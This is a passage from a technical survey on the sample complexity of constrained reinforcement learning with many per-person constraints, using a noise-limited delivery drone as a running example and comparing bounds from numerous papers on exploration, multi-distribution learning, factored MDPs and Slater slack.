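Miryoosefi and Jin show how to use reward-free exploration to solve a CMDP. They treat the m costs as one vector with m entries, and the limits as a region that the vector of expected costs should lie in. The drone first explores for as long as the reward-free method requires. After that, the algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. Using the exploration data, compute a policy that does well for the current weights on the residents' noise.
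2. Fly one sortie with this policy and record the noise in every home.
3. Increase the weights of residents whose noise was above their limit, decrease the others, and scale the weights down if the whole vector has become too long.

The algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it computed. To include the reward, Miryoosefi and Jin add a constraint that the policy's reward must reach a certain threshold, then search for the highest threshold at which all the constraints can still be met.

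The cycle adds little to the amount of data. It needs about H² · log(m/δ)/ε² sorties, ignoring constants, which for the drone at ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.05 is about 600,000. Exploration takes billions. The number of constraints therefore matters mainly through the exploration phase, where Miryoosefi and Jin use a covering argument like that of Wu and colleagues. In total, their method needs about

min{m, S} · H⁴SA/ε²

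episodes for small ε. Their learner doesn't have to know the costs in advance, but it does have to see a measurement of every cost at every step.

Miryoosefi and Jin compare their bound with those of two earlier methods. *Constrained Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Concave-Convex and Knapsack Settings* (Brantley et al., 2020) has a bound of m²H³S²A/ε². With 10,000 constraints, the factor m² alone is 100 million, and for the drone the whole bound is 5 million times as large as Miryoosefi and Jin's. Both are upper bounds, so we can't infer from the ratio how the methods would compare in practice. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu et al., 2021) has the smallest of the three bounds, min{m,S} · H³SA/ε². It also bounds the regret during learning, which Miryoosefi and Jin cannot do because their agent explores without regard to reward or cost.

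### How long is a cost vector?

These comparisons depend on the units in which each paper measures costs. Miryoosefi and Jin assume that the cost vector at each step has a Euclidean length of at most 1, so the squares of all m costs add up to at most 1. Per-person limits don't naturally fit this assumption. If 10,000 residents can each hear one unit of noise at once, the vector's length can reach √10,000 = 100.

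To apply the theorem, we would have to divide all the costs by 100. An error of 0.09 units for one resident then becomes 0.0009, and because the bound contains 1/ε², the number of episodes rises by a factor of 10,000. In general, keeping the same accuracy for each person can require m times as many episodes. For the drone, the rate rises from 2 trillion sorties to 20 quadrillion, even though the factor min{m,S} has stopped growing.

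The penalty is smaller if each flight disturbs only a small share of the residents at a time. Suppose every zone has 100 residents and at most four neighbouring zones. At any moment, the drone causes one unit of noise for 100 people and 0.3 units for up to 400 others. The squares of these noise levels add up to at most 100 + 400 × 0.09 = 136, so the extra factor is at most 136 instead of 10,000. This factor depends on how many people the drone can disturb at once, so it would stay the same if the town had ten times as many zones, although S would be larger.

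The additional data also provides a stronger guarantee. Miryoosefi and Jin bound the Euclidean distance between the vector of expected costs and the permitted region. If this distance is at most 0.09 in the original units, no resident's expected noise exceeds her limit by more than 0.09, and the total excess across the town is at most 9 units. Separate guarantees of 0.09 per person would allow a total excess of 900 units.

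If the designers only want the separate guarantees, they can avoid the penalty by using weights that sum to 1, as Wu and colleagues do. A weighted average of costs between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1, so the costs don't need rescaling. The largest excess any resident suffers equals the largest weighted average of the excesses, because the designers can put all the weight on that resident. The cycle would need a different rule for updating the weights, such as the multiplicative weights method, which multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. The number of rounds would still grow only with log m. The bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues also suggests that the extra factor of m is avoidable, because it applies to each resident separately and contains S² but only log m.

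Two bounds with the same factor of min{m,S} can give different guarantees. For per-person constraints, the guarantee depends on whether ε limits each person's excess or the norm of the whole vector of excesses, and on how large the costs may be before any rescaling.

### When there are as many states as people

A limit at S helps only if S is smaller than m. If every resident had a separate zone, S would also be 10,000, and min{m,S} would equal m.

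Miryoosefi and Jin also consider linear MDPs, which can have any number of states. The transition probabilities for each state-action pair are a combination of d basic patterns, weighted by d numbers called features. Their method needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes in this setting, a bound that depends on m only logarithmically and does not depend on S. With 20 features, this bound is about 300 times smaller than their bound for a drone with 10,000 separate zones.

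But the costs must also be linear in the same features, which is a strong assumption when each person has a different cost function. With 20 features, every resident's noise function would have to be a combination of the same 20 functions. That might be reasonable for a few broad kinds of noise that affect large parts of the town. But if each resident hears only the drone's flights over her own zone, no resident's cost function is a combination of the others'. The model then needs at least 10,000 features, so the factor d³ is at least a trillion.

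## When each observation reveals only some people's costs

The bounds that grow slowly with m assume that the learner either knows every cost function or sees everyone's cost each time it acts. The second assumption is also common in the theory of bandits, which are single-state decision problems where the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees a random payoff. In *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025), the learner observes all m constraint costs of the chosen arm in every round. In *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* (2026), it sees the chosen arm's whole vector of rewards each time.

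Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show how much sharing data can save. Their learner knows m reward functions in advance and has to find a good policy for each. It keeps one model of the transitions for all of them, and before each episode it draws at random which reward function to pursue. From time to time it makes an optimistic and a cautious estimate for each function, then raises the chance of drawing those where the two estimates differ most. This takes about

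log(m) · SAH³/ε²

episodes, up to further logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds had a second term, which for the drone at ε = 0.09 came to about 180 billion sorties. Without it, the rate is about 9 billion sorties for 10,000 reward functions.

### One phone call per sortie

Suppose instead that the drone's operator has no formula for the noise and no microphones. After each flight, the operator phones one resident, who reports hearing between 0 and 20 units of noise. The operator wants to check one fixed policy by estimating every resident's expected noise to within 0.09 units, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate.

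The coin formula, rescaled to this range, gives the number of reports needed from each resident:

n = H² · ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

The operator needs about 91,000 reports if the town has one resident, and 318,000 from each resident if it has 10,000. If every resident reported after every sortie, 318,000 sorties would be enough. With one call per sortie, the operator needs m·n sorties, or 3.2 billion. This total grows as m·log m, so it is 35,000 times larger for 10,000 residents than for one.

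A learner that has to choose among policies needs more than this. It could estimate each resident's noise for every manoeuvre over every zone, which would take about 2 million recordings per resident for each of the 1,000 state-action pairs at the same ε. If every move produced a recording from every home, this would take 2 billion moves spread evenly over the pairs, or 100 million sorties. If each move produced a recording from only one home, it would take a trillion sorties. That is ten times as many as the rate for reward-free exploration gives, so measuring people's costs would take more sorties than learning how the drone moves.

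The extra factor of m need not arise when feedback comes only from the people a flight disturbs. If everyone who hears the drone reports it, a missing report means a cost of zero, so the operator learns all 10,000 costs. The factor appears when a report may be missing only because nobody asked that person.

### Testing one limit at a time

*Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) analyses a bandit with this kind of feedback. The paper's example is drug discovery, where chemists measure potency, toxicity and solubility in separate experiments. At each step the learner picks an arm and one test to run on it. It must find the best-performing arm among those whose average cost is below ½ on all m constraints.

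They proved a lower bound on the expected number of tests, assuming measurements with Gaussian noise. If μᵢ is the winning arm's average cost to person i, showing that this arm meets every limit takes at least

2 · ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ 1/(μᵢ − ½)²

tests, where the sum runs over all m people. Suppose the arm is a delivery route, the noise has variance 1, and δ = 0.05. If the average cost is 0.4 for each of 10,000 residents, the bound is 4.2 million tests. If it is 0.1, so that everyone is far below the limit, the bound falls to 265,000. Both figures are proportional to the number of residents.

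Rejecting a route can take far fewer tests, because one broken limit is enough. If one resident's average cost is 0.9, the corresponding bound is only 27 tests, not counting those needed to find her. Cai and Kandasamy say that the number of samples their algorithm collects does not grow linearly with the number of constraints. This can be true of the main part of the sampling needed to reject an arm, but not of the total, because the algorithm begins by running every test once on every arm and still has to check all m limits for the winner.

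Mukherjee and Moharir (2026), in *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits*, fix the number of tests in advance and ask how likely the learner is to choose wrongly. In one example, an advertiser wants the best advertisement that meets a minimum threshold in every demographic segment, and each test shows one advertisement's result in one segment. Their measure of difficulty also sums 1/gap² over the segments, where the gap is the distance from the threshold. The probability of error falls exponentially in the number of tests divided by this difficulty. When the sum makes up most of the difficulty and the gaps are similar, ten times as many segments require ten times as many tests.

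With a microphone in every home, the number of flights needed to find one unknown resident over her limit grew only with log m. If each report instead covers one person and the residents' costs are unrelated, the operator needs on the order of 1/ε² reports from each resident, so the total grows linearly with m. A bandit is a CMDP with one state and one step, so linear growth is also unavoidable for CMDPs in the worst case.

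Research on hidden feedback in problems with many states has mainly studied a single reward or cost function. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees its reward only if it accepts a penalty. Computing the exact value of that information is intractable even for bandits, so the paper uses heuristics. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) infers an unknown cost function from an evaluator's feedback, and reduces the number of questions by asking only about behaviour unlike what the evaluator has already seen.

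The number of questions can be much smaller than the number of actions. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) reports a simulation of a small problem with one reward function, in which a learner needed about 2,000 steps in the environment but only 150 questions to a human teacher. At 150 questions each, 10,000 residents would have to answer 1.5 million in total, unless the operator could assume that similar people have similar costs and pool their answers.

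### Learning one rule for many groups

Multi-distribution learning is a branch of statistics in which the learner must sample m groups separately and find one prediction rule that works for all of them. For example, the operator might want a single model that uses the weather and the flight path to predict whether a household will be disturbed. The model should be accurate even for the household it predicts worst. The operator chooses which household each example comes from.

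If it collected enough data to learn a rule for each household separately, the cost would be m times that of a single household. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, proved that about

(ln G + m · ln(m/δ)) / ε²

examples are enough, where G is the number of candidate rules. The cost of finding a good rule, ln G, appears once instead of m times. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound, so the term proportional to m has to stay.

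Their algorithm is a game in which one player shifts weight towards rules that make few errors on the current mixture of households, and the other shifts weight towards households for which the current rules do badly. The first player needs only one new example per round, drawn from a household picked according to the current household weights, because a single example can score every rule. The second needs an example from each of the m households, but these examples don't depend on the first player's weights, so the algorithm reuses them for m rounds. On average, each round therefore needs only two new examples.

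Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, extended this to infinite sets of rules with a finite VC dimension d, a standard measure of how complex a set of rules is. Their method needs about (d + m)/ε² examples, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. With d = m = 10,000, that is about 20,000/ε², compared with 100 million/ε² for learning each household separately. At the same time, Peng (2023) proved a slightly larger bound in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*.

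This saving requires randomisation. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues proved that a learner that must return a single deterministic rule from the set may need dm/ε² examples, as many as with separate learning. The learner also has to choose its samples as it goes, but it can do so in batches. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) reach the near-optimal total in about √m rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, 10,000 households would need about 100 rounds of phone calls.

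Even when the groups share one best rule, checking that it works for each of them can cost more than finding it. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study data in which a limited fraction of the labels is wrong. One group needs about d/ε examples. With m groups, the learner needs at least about

d/ε + m · min{1/ε², d/ε}

In the proof, one unknown group contains a hard case and the others are ordinary, so the learner has to test every group to find it. The operator has the same problem when one resident may be above her limit and it isn't known which one.

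### Why the saving does not fully reach CMDPs

CMDPs have the same separation between shared and individual sampling requirements. The drone learns the transitions once, but needs additional samples to measure each resident's noise.

A primal-dual method can still improve the policy when the operator sees only some residents' costs, because this step needs only the sum of the costs weighted by the multipliers. The operator can estimate that sum by phoning residents at random, with probabilities proportional to their multipliers. Updating the multipliers is harder because the operator has to know whose limits the current policy breaks.

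In multi-distribution learning, the second player could reuse old examples for this purpose because any rule can be scored on any example. A resident's report, however, describes the noise from the policy the drone flew that day, so it may be misleading once the policy changes. Miryoosefi and Jin's cycle takes about 600,000 sorties when every home reports. If each report required its own sortie, the drone would have to repeat each one 10,000 times, for a total of 6 billion sorties in addition to the exploration phase. The operator could make old data reusable by estimating the noise of each manoeuvre separately, but that would take the trillion sorties calculated above.

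Multi-distribution learning also lets the learner draw an example from any group it chooses, just as a generative model lets it sample any state-action pair. The drone, however, has to fly to a place to learn about it.

### When people are part of the state

So far the residents' circumstances have been fixed. Now suppose each resident is either asleep or awake, noise can wake her, and waking her has a higher cost than disturbing her while she is awake. The state must then include the drone's zone and whether each resident is asleep. With ten residents, there are 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 states. With 10,000 residents, the number of states has 3,013 digits.

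Bounds with a factor of min{m, S} no longer improve on a factor of m, because S is always larger than m. Every other factor of S at least doubles with each additional resident, much as S grew with each queue in the communication network.

A changing circumstance, such as whether people are asleep, needs to be part of the state only when the drone's actions change it or a good policy would respond to it. If people fall asleep and wake at predictable times whatever the drone does, a cost function that varies by step can include the average effect.

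Factored MDPs avoid much of the growth by describing the state as a list of components, each of which depends directly on only a few others. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a production line where each machine affects only its neighbours. In the town, whether a resident is awake at the next step might depend only on whether she is awake now, where the drone is and which manoeuvre it makes. The learner then has 2 × 100 × 10 = 2,000 combinations to learn about for each resident, however many other people live there.

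For n components with at most J combinations each, Chen and colleagues proved that regret over T steps is at most about

√(nHJT)

up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term for learning the rewards. The learner has to know in advance which components affect which. The theorem covers reward without cost limits, but it shows how much the structure saves: n is 10,001 for the drone and 10,000 residents, and the number of states no longer appears as a factor.

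The bound also includes the logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 6,900 and contributes a second factor of √m. Over a trillion steps, going from one resident to 10,000 raises the bound about 900-fold. To keep the average loss equally small, the learner would need roughly 800,000 times as many steps. This growth is far slower than exponential but far faster than log m. The true requirement may be lower, since Chen and colleagues' lower bound does not grow with the number of components when all have the same J.

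The saving also depends on people having little influence on one another. If a woken resident may wake five neighbours, each person's next condition depends on six people, and J rises from 2,000 to 64,000. With 20 neighbours, J would be about 2 billion.

### Remaining budgets as part of the state

Chen and colleagues apply their method to a problem with m budgets, in which an episode ends as soon as the total cost exceeds any of them. A good policy has to account for the remaining budgets, so they become part of the state. If each budget has b possible levels, the number of states is S·bᵐ. An ordinary learning algorithm would have regret of about √(HSAT·bᵐ).

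Treating each budget as a separate component replaces bᵐ with roughly 1 + mb. They then remove the factor of b by using a further piece of structure. The noise a resident hears depends on the drone's zone and manoeuvre but not on how much of her budget remains, so the learner can estimate it once and subtract it from whatever is left. The final bound is about

√(mHSAT · (log(SAT) + m · log b))

When m is large, the second term in the brackets dominates and regret grows in proportion to m. Chen and colleagues note that their dependence on the number of constraints may not be the best possible, but that this number is often much smaller than the other quantities. When there is a limit for each resident, however, the number of constraints is larger than S and A.

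The theorem assumes that costs are whole multiples of a fixed unit and take a limited number of values. It also assumes that the learner sees the whole cost vector at every step, so the bound does not cover an operator who can phone only one resident. Computation still grows exponentially with m, because the policy needs an action for every combination of remaining budgets.

### Many small problems with a shared limit

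Some problems involving thousands of people split up more easily. For example, a service might send medication reminders to 10,000 patients, each in one of five conditions. A reminder affects and annoys only the patient who receives it. A joint model would have 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, but the service can treat each patient as a separate MDP with five states. A limit on one patient's annoyance then involves only that patient's MDP.

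The patients may still compete for a shared resource, such as a nurse's time. *Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Yu and Neely, 2017) studies parallel MDPs that share only global constraints of this kind. Its algorithm computes multipliers from past data, then makes a separate decision for each MDP. For the reminder service, the multiplier would be a penalty on using the nurse's time. When the nurse is overbooked, the penalty rises and the algorithm schedules fewer visits for each patient.

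Both regret and total constraint violation grow at most in proportion to √T over T time steps, even though rewards and costs may change over time and the learner sees them only after acting. Regret is measured against the best fixed randomised policy that meets the constraints. In the version in *Asynchronous Optimization over weakly Coupled Renewal Systems* (2021), the policies considered include those that coordinate all the MDPs. Any effect of the number of MDPs is in the constants, not in the √T rate.

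Data collection is also easier here. The total number of observations needed still grows with the number of patients, but if all of them use the service every day, 10,000 patients supply 10,000 times as many observations per day as one patient. The time needed to estimate everyone's costs then grows only with log m. A single drone cannot collect data in parallel like this. It also cannot choose a separate action for each resident, because one manoeuvre may be heard in 500 homes.

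## Slater slack and how it shrinks as constraints are added

Because one manoeuvre may disturb hundreds of residents, a single policy has to satisfy all their limits together. The Slater slack ζ measures how much room the limits leave. Under a policy π, resident i has a margin of bᵢ − Cᵢ(π), the difference between her limit and her expected noise. The slack is the smallest margin in town under the policy that makes this smallest margin as large as possible:

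ζ = max over π of min over i of (bᵢ − Cᵢ(π))

Buckley and colleagues use this definition for CMDPs with several constraints. A safest policy is one that attains the maximum. If ζ is positive, a safest policy keeps every resident strictly below her limit, and the CMDP satisfies Slater's condition.

Adding a constraint can never raise the Slater slack ζ, which is the maximum over policies of the smallest constraint margin. Under any given policy, the smallest of m + 1 margins is no larger than the smallest of the first m, so the maximum over policies cannot rise either.

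Adding a resident leaves the slack ζ unchanged if some safest policy also gives her a margin of at least ζ. This always happens if she hears the same noise as an existing resident whose limit is at least as strict as hers. But adding just one resident beside the depot can make ζ negative.

Constraints that change over time can also reduce the slack. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) covers constraints that an adversary may change in every episode. It defines slack here as the smallest margin over all constraints and all T episodes, under one fixed policy. In effect, m changing constraints count as up to mT fixed ones, so adding episodes can reduce the slack but not increase it.

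### The least favourable weights

Suppose an opponent gives each resident a weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to 1, and tries to make the weighted average of the margins as small as possible. Against a known policy, the opponent puts all the weight on the resident with the smallest margin. The smallest margin therefore equals the smallest weighted average. This average is linear in the occupancy measure and also in the weights, so von Neumann's minimax theorem lets us swap the order of the maximum and the minimum:

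ζ = min over w of max over π of Σ wᵢ · (bᵢ − Cᵢ(π))

In words, ζ is the best weighted-average margin that a policy can achieve when the weights are as unfavourable as possible.

This form is useful for calculating ζ. With the weights fixed, finding the best policy means solving an ordinary MDP with the single cost Σ wᵢcᵢ. Any choice of weights therefore gives an upper bound on ζ, and any policy gives a lower bound. If the bounds are equal, their common value is ζ.

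### A ceiling on the multipliers

The slack also limits how high the Lagrange multipliers can go. Let V\* be the reward of the best policy that meets the limits, and let π_s be a safest policy. At the correct multipliers, no policy has a Lagrangian value above V\*. This applies to π_s too, and its margins are all at least ζ, so

V\* ≥ V(π_s) + Σ λᵢ · (bᵢ − Cᵢ(π_s)) ≥ V(π_s) + ζ · Σ λᵢ

If the reward per episode lies between 0 and H, rearranging gives

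Σ λᵢ ≤ H/ζ

Vaswani and colleagues proved a similar bound for one constraint. Their bound is about twice as large because it has to hold in a model estimated from data. With many constraints, the bound applies to the sum of the multipliers, so additional constraints do not raise it unless they reduce the Slater slack ζ.

### Three towns

How much ζ falls depends on what the drone has to do.

In the first town, the drone may stay grounded and make no noise, so each resident's margin equals her limit. Noise cannot be negative, so no policy can give a larger margin, and the slack ζ equals the smallest limit in town. If everyone has a limit of 1, the slack is 1 whether the town has one resident or 10,000. Adding a resident with a limit of 0.01 would reduce the slack to 0.01, whatever the town's size.

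In the second town, the drone must spend all 20 steps of a sortie hovering over occupied or empty zones. Each step exposes the residents of the zone below to one unit of noise. We ignore travel and give everyone a limit of 0.25. While at least one zone is empty, the drone can hover there, and ζ is 0.25. Once all 100 zones are occupied, its best policy is to pick a zone at random for each step. Every resident then hears 0.2 units on average, which leaves a margin of 0.05. The average noise across zones is 0.2 under every policy, so no policy can leave every zone a larger margin, and ζ is exactly 0.05.

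Occupying the first 99 zones does not change the slack ζ, but occupying the last one cuts it to a fifth, so a bound proportional to 1/ζ² grows 25-fold. Further residents have no effect because they hear the same noise as their neighbours. If the sorties lasted 24 steps, occupying the last zone would instead reduce ζ to 0.01, and 1/ζ² would grow 625-fold.

In the third town, people want the drone to visit them. It serves one person per step, so m people share H units of service per sortie. Each person is entitled to at least H/(2m). An equal division gives each person H/m, which is H/(2m) more than the minimum. No policy can give everyone more than H/m, so ζ is H/(2m).

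Here each new person reduces the slack, and 1/ζ² grows as m². With 20 steps, ζ is 10 for one person and 0.001 for 10,000 people, so 1/ζ² grows by a factor of 100 million. The slack shrinks because each person's share of the service shrinks, not because the town is overcommitted. The entitlements add up to half of the available service for any m.

### The price of never exceeding a limit

A learner can achieve strict feasibility by planning for limits that are tighter than the real ones by Δ. If its cost estimates are wrong by at most Δ, the resulting policy still meets the real limits.

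Tightening the limits reduces the reward by an amount that depends on the slack. Suppose the drone follows a safest policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best feasible policy otherwise. The safest policy has margins of at least ζ and the best feasible policy has margins of at least zero, so the mixture has margins of at least Δ. It loses at most a fraction Δ/ζ of the reward, or ΔH/ζ. To keep this loss below ε, the learner has to set Δ to about εζ/H and estimate the costs to within about that amount. The data needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so strict feasibility takes about (H/ζ)² times as much data as relaxed feasibility.

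Vaswani and colleagues proved this for one constraint and a generative model, and Liu and colleagues did so for online learning. Up to constants and logarithms, and with H standing for 1/(1−γ) in the first paper, the rate rises from SAH³/ε² to

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

Under strict feasibility, ε limits only the loss of reward. If the operator accepts a loss of 1 out of a possible 20, the online rate is 51 billion sorties at a slack of 0.25 and 1.3 trillion at a slack of 0.05. The relaxed rate, 1 billion sorties at ε = 0.09, does not depend on the slack.

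The dependence on 1/ζ² is unavoidable in the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues explain why with a two-armed bandit, recast here as two delivery routes. The first earns 20 and exceeds the noise limit by 0.05. The second earns nothing and stays 0.05 below the limit. The best policy flies each route half the time and earns 10. Suppose the learner underestimates the second route's margin by 0.01 but knows everything else exactly. To be safe, it has to fly that route 56% of the time, so it earns only 8.9. If the routes were 0.25 above and below the limit, the same error would reduce the reward only to 9.8. The same estimation error therefore loses more reward when the slack is smaller.

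The full proof uses one base CMDP and SA variants of it. Each variant changes the transition probability of a single state-action pair, which shifts the cost by about εζ/H and creates a better policy. A learner that must succeed in every variant has to test all SA pairs to that accuracy. Liu and colleagues point out that the lower bound also holds online, because a generative model can simulate an online learner's episodes.

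Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found the same gap in CMDPs that run indefinitely and limit the average cost per step. With a generative model and one constraint, their rates are

SA(B + W)/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SA(B + W)/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility.

Here B bounds the expected time before the system settles into the states it keeps returning to, and W bounds how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost. The upper bounds need an extra assumption about variance. The matching lower bound applies to methods that sample every state-action pair equally often.

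The factor H² is missing from this gap only because the units differ. A slack of 0.05 per 20-step sortie is 0.0025 per step, and 1/0.0025² and (20/0.05)² both equal 160,000.

Under relaxed feasibility, bounds need not depend on ζ because the tolerance adds slack. If the learner loosens every limit by ε, the slack becomes ζ + ε, so the multipliers sum to at most H/ε however small ζ is. Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in qπ-realizable Constrained MDPs*, note that one cannot simply replace ζ with ε in the strict case, where the policy must meet the original limits. They study learners that approximate values with a simplified model. If that model is slightly wrong, only their strict guarantee needs additional assumptions about the size of the error.

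### When the tolerance exceeds the entitlement

Relaxed feasibility solves the problem in the second town. At ε = 0.09, a resident may hear 0.34 units instead of 0.25, and this tolerance is as meaningful after the last zone fills up as before.

Relaxing the constraints does not help in the third town, where each of 10,000 people is entitled to 0.001 units of service per sortie. At ε = 0.09, a policy could ignore almost everyone and still satisfy the relaxed constraints. To guarantee each person at least half of their entitlement, ε can be at most 0.0005. The rate SAH³/ε² is then 32 trillion sorties, compared with 320,000 for a town of one person with the same relative tolerance. The ratio is again m², because ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/m.

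Vaswani and colleagues mention that the reward and the constraint can have different tolerances. The operator could therefore accept a larger loss of reward, but would still need the same accuracy for each person's service.

The true requirement in this town may grow much more slowly than m², because the general bounds allow for costs that vary widely, while each person here receives service only rarely. Suppose the operator checks an equal-shares policy by counting visits, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a visit at each step. To estimate everyone's service to within half of their entitlement with 95% confidence, the operator needs about 500 million sorties under Hoeffding's inequality. Bernstein's inequality is tighter for such small probabilities and lowers the number to about 225,000, which grows as m·log m. These counts are for checking one fixed policy, and learning a good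 one may take more.

### From one constraint to many

All the single-constraint results are somewhat informative about problems with more constraints. The lower bound still holds with m constraints, since m − 1 of them can be too loose to matter. The argument for tightening also carries over, because a safest policy satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least ζ.

This lets us convert a relaxed method for many constraints into a strict one. The learner tightens every limit by Δ = εζ/(2H) and then runs the relaxed method with Δ in place of ε. For the method of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, the result is a bound of about

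S²AH⁵ · log(m)/(ε²ζ²)

samples when the cost functions are known. Apart from the logarithm, m affects this bound only through ζ.

Buckley and colleagues' strict bound for m constraints is much larger, at m³SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). They suspect the cubic factor is too high, since the bound for an earlier method by Bai and colleagues is only linear in m, though it has one more factor of H. Buckley and colleagues attribute their bound's extra m² to the union bound over their grid of multipliers.

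Another step in their proof would also produce this factor. Tightening the limits loses some reward, and they bound this loss by 2mΔ times the largest multiplier. Δ therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/m, and the amount of data grows with 1/Δ². But the loss depends on the sum of the multipliers, which is at most of order H/ζ for any m. Using the sum instead should leave only one factor of m.

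Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, do limit the sum. Their learner is offline, which means that it has a fixed set of recorded data and cannot collect more. It tightens the limits and returns a policy that meets all of them with high probability, using about

min{SA, S + m} · C · H⁶/(ε²ζ²)

samples. C measures how poorly the records cover the states and actions that the best policy uses.

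The factor S + m comes from the linear program, which has S + m constraints (S flow equations and m limits). A program of this form has an optimal solution with no more positive entries than constraints, so some optimal policy uses at most S + m state-action pairs, capped at the SA pairs that exist. For the drone's 100 zones and 10 manoeuvres, the factor is 101 with one resident and reaches its maximum of 1,000 with 900 residents.

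Chen and colleagues also proved that an offline learner needs at least about min{SA, S + m}·C·H³/ε² samples in the worst case. Their example shows how constraints can make a fixed CMDP harder to learn. In some states, the agent has many actions that may or may not be profitable. The constraints restrict each of these actions to a small share of the agent's choices, so the best policy has to combine all the profitable ones, and the learner has to identify them. Without the constraints, the learner would need to find only one profitable action.

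The factor never exceeds SA, so this does not imply that many constraints raise the requirement for online learning or a generative model above the usual SA. An offline learner can do better than SA when its data concentrate on the few actions that a good policy needs, but the constraints can remove this advantage.

The table lists the bounds without constants or logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues count episodes, while the others count samples. In the average-reward case, ζ is the slack per step.

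| Source | Data | Constraints | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | generative model | 1 | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Liu and colleagues | online | 1 | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Wei and colleagues | generative model, average reward | 1 | SA(B + W)/ε² | SA(B + W)/(ε²ζ²) |
| Buckley and colleagues | generative model | m | mSAH³/ε² | m³SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
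| Chen and colleagues | offline | m | no separate bound | min{SA, S + m} · C · H⁶/(ε²ζ²) |

Some analyses require more slack as m grows, although the slack itself can only shrink. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* uses the condition

ζ ≥ H · √(112m) / T^(1/8)

for T episodes. Since ζ is at most H, the condition cannot hold until T reaches (112m)⁴. That is 157 million episodes for one constraint and about 1.6 × 10²⁴ for 10,000. The paper introduces the condition because regret bounds that contain 1/ζ can become poor when the slack is very small.

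### Finding out how much slack there is

A learner needs to know ζ, or a positive lower bound on it, to decide how far to tighten the limits. Liu et al. treat it as an input to their algorithm, and Wei et al. and Chen et al. also assume the learner knows a suitable value.

Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ for one constraint. The learner ignores the reward and looks for the policy with the largest margin, which is an ordinary MDP problem. It starts with an error of H and halves it in each round, so each round takes four times as many samples as the last. It stops when the estimated margin is at least nine times the error. For a slack of 0.05 and H = 20, this takes at most 12 halvings. The total is about SAH³/ζ² samples, fewer than strict learning needs by a factor of H²/ε², or 400 at ε = 1.

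With many constraints, finding a safest policy is no longer an ordinary MDP, because the learner also has to find the least favourable weights. Buckley and colleagues leave the difficulty of estimating ζ in this case to future work. If the cost functions are known, however, the learner can add one unknown z to the linear program, drop the reward and solve

maximise z

subject to Σ q(h,s,a) · cᵢ(h,s,a) + z ≤ bᵢ for each i = 1, …, m

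together with the flow equations. The largest z is ζ. If the learner's model predicts every resident's noise to within η under every policy, its estimate of ζ is also within η. The same stopping rule then works. With the confidence sets of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, it would take about S²AH³·log(m)/ζ² samples.

A cautious operator may not need to estimate ζ. Buckley and colleagues note that any positive lower bound on ζ is enough, though using one requires more samples. The margins of one policy known to be safe provide such a bound. In the first town, keeping the drone grounded gives the exact value of ζ without any data.

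Offline learners have less freedom in where they find slack. Chen and colleagues assume that the slack exists among the policies that the recorded data cover. If the recorded flights never include a quiet route, the learner cannot count on that route for slack.

An estimate of the slack can become wrong when someone moves in. Suppose the operator of the second town measured a slack of 0.25 before the last zone filled up, and tightened the limits by Δ = 0.25/40 = 0.00625, expecting to lose at most 0.5 units of reward. If the real slack is now 0.05, the same tightening could lose 2.5 units. The ceiling on the multipliers would also be too low, at 80 instead of 400, so a primal-dual method that keeps to it might be unable to penalize noise enough to enforce the limits.

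### Zero and negative slack

If sorties in the second town lasted 25 steps, the slack would be exactly zero once every zone was occupied. The only feasible policies would give every zone exactly 0.25 units of noise. If gusts sometimes pushed the drone into a neighbouring zone, the learner would have to correct for them perfectly. Any error in its estimates would expose some residents to noise above their limits, and there would be no room to tighten the limits as a precaution.

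Chen and colleagues proved that offline learners cannot in general avoid violations without Slater's condition, even with one constraint. For any algorithm and any number of samples N, there is a CMDP on which the expected violation is at least about √(SCH³/N), up to a maximum of order H. Halving this bound takes four times as many samples. The stopping rule for estimating ζ also fails when the slack is zero, because the estimated margin never becomes nine times as large as the error and the learner keeps sampling forever.

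Relaxed feasibility is the simplest way to do without Slater's condition. Loosening every limit by ε gives the learner a slack of ε, and the relaxed bounds in the table do not contain ζ. The excess then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the same rate as in the lower bound of Chen and colleagues.

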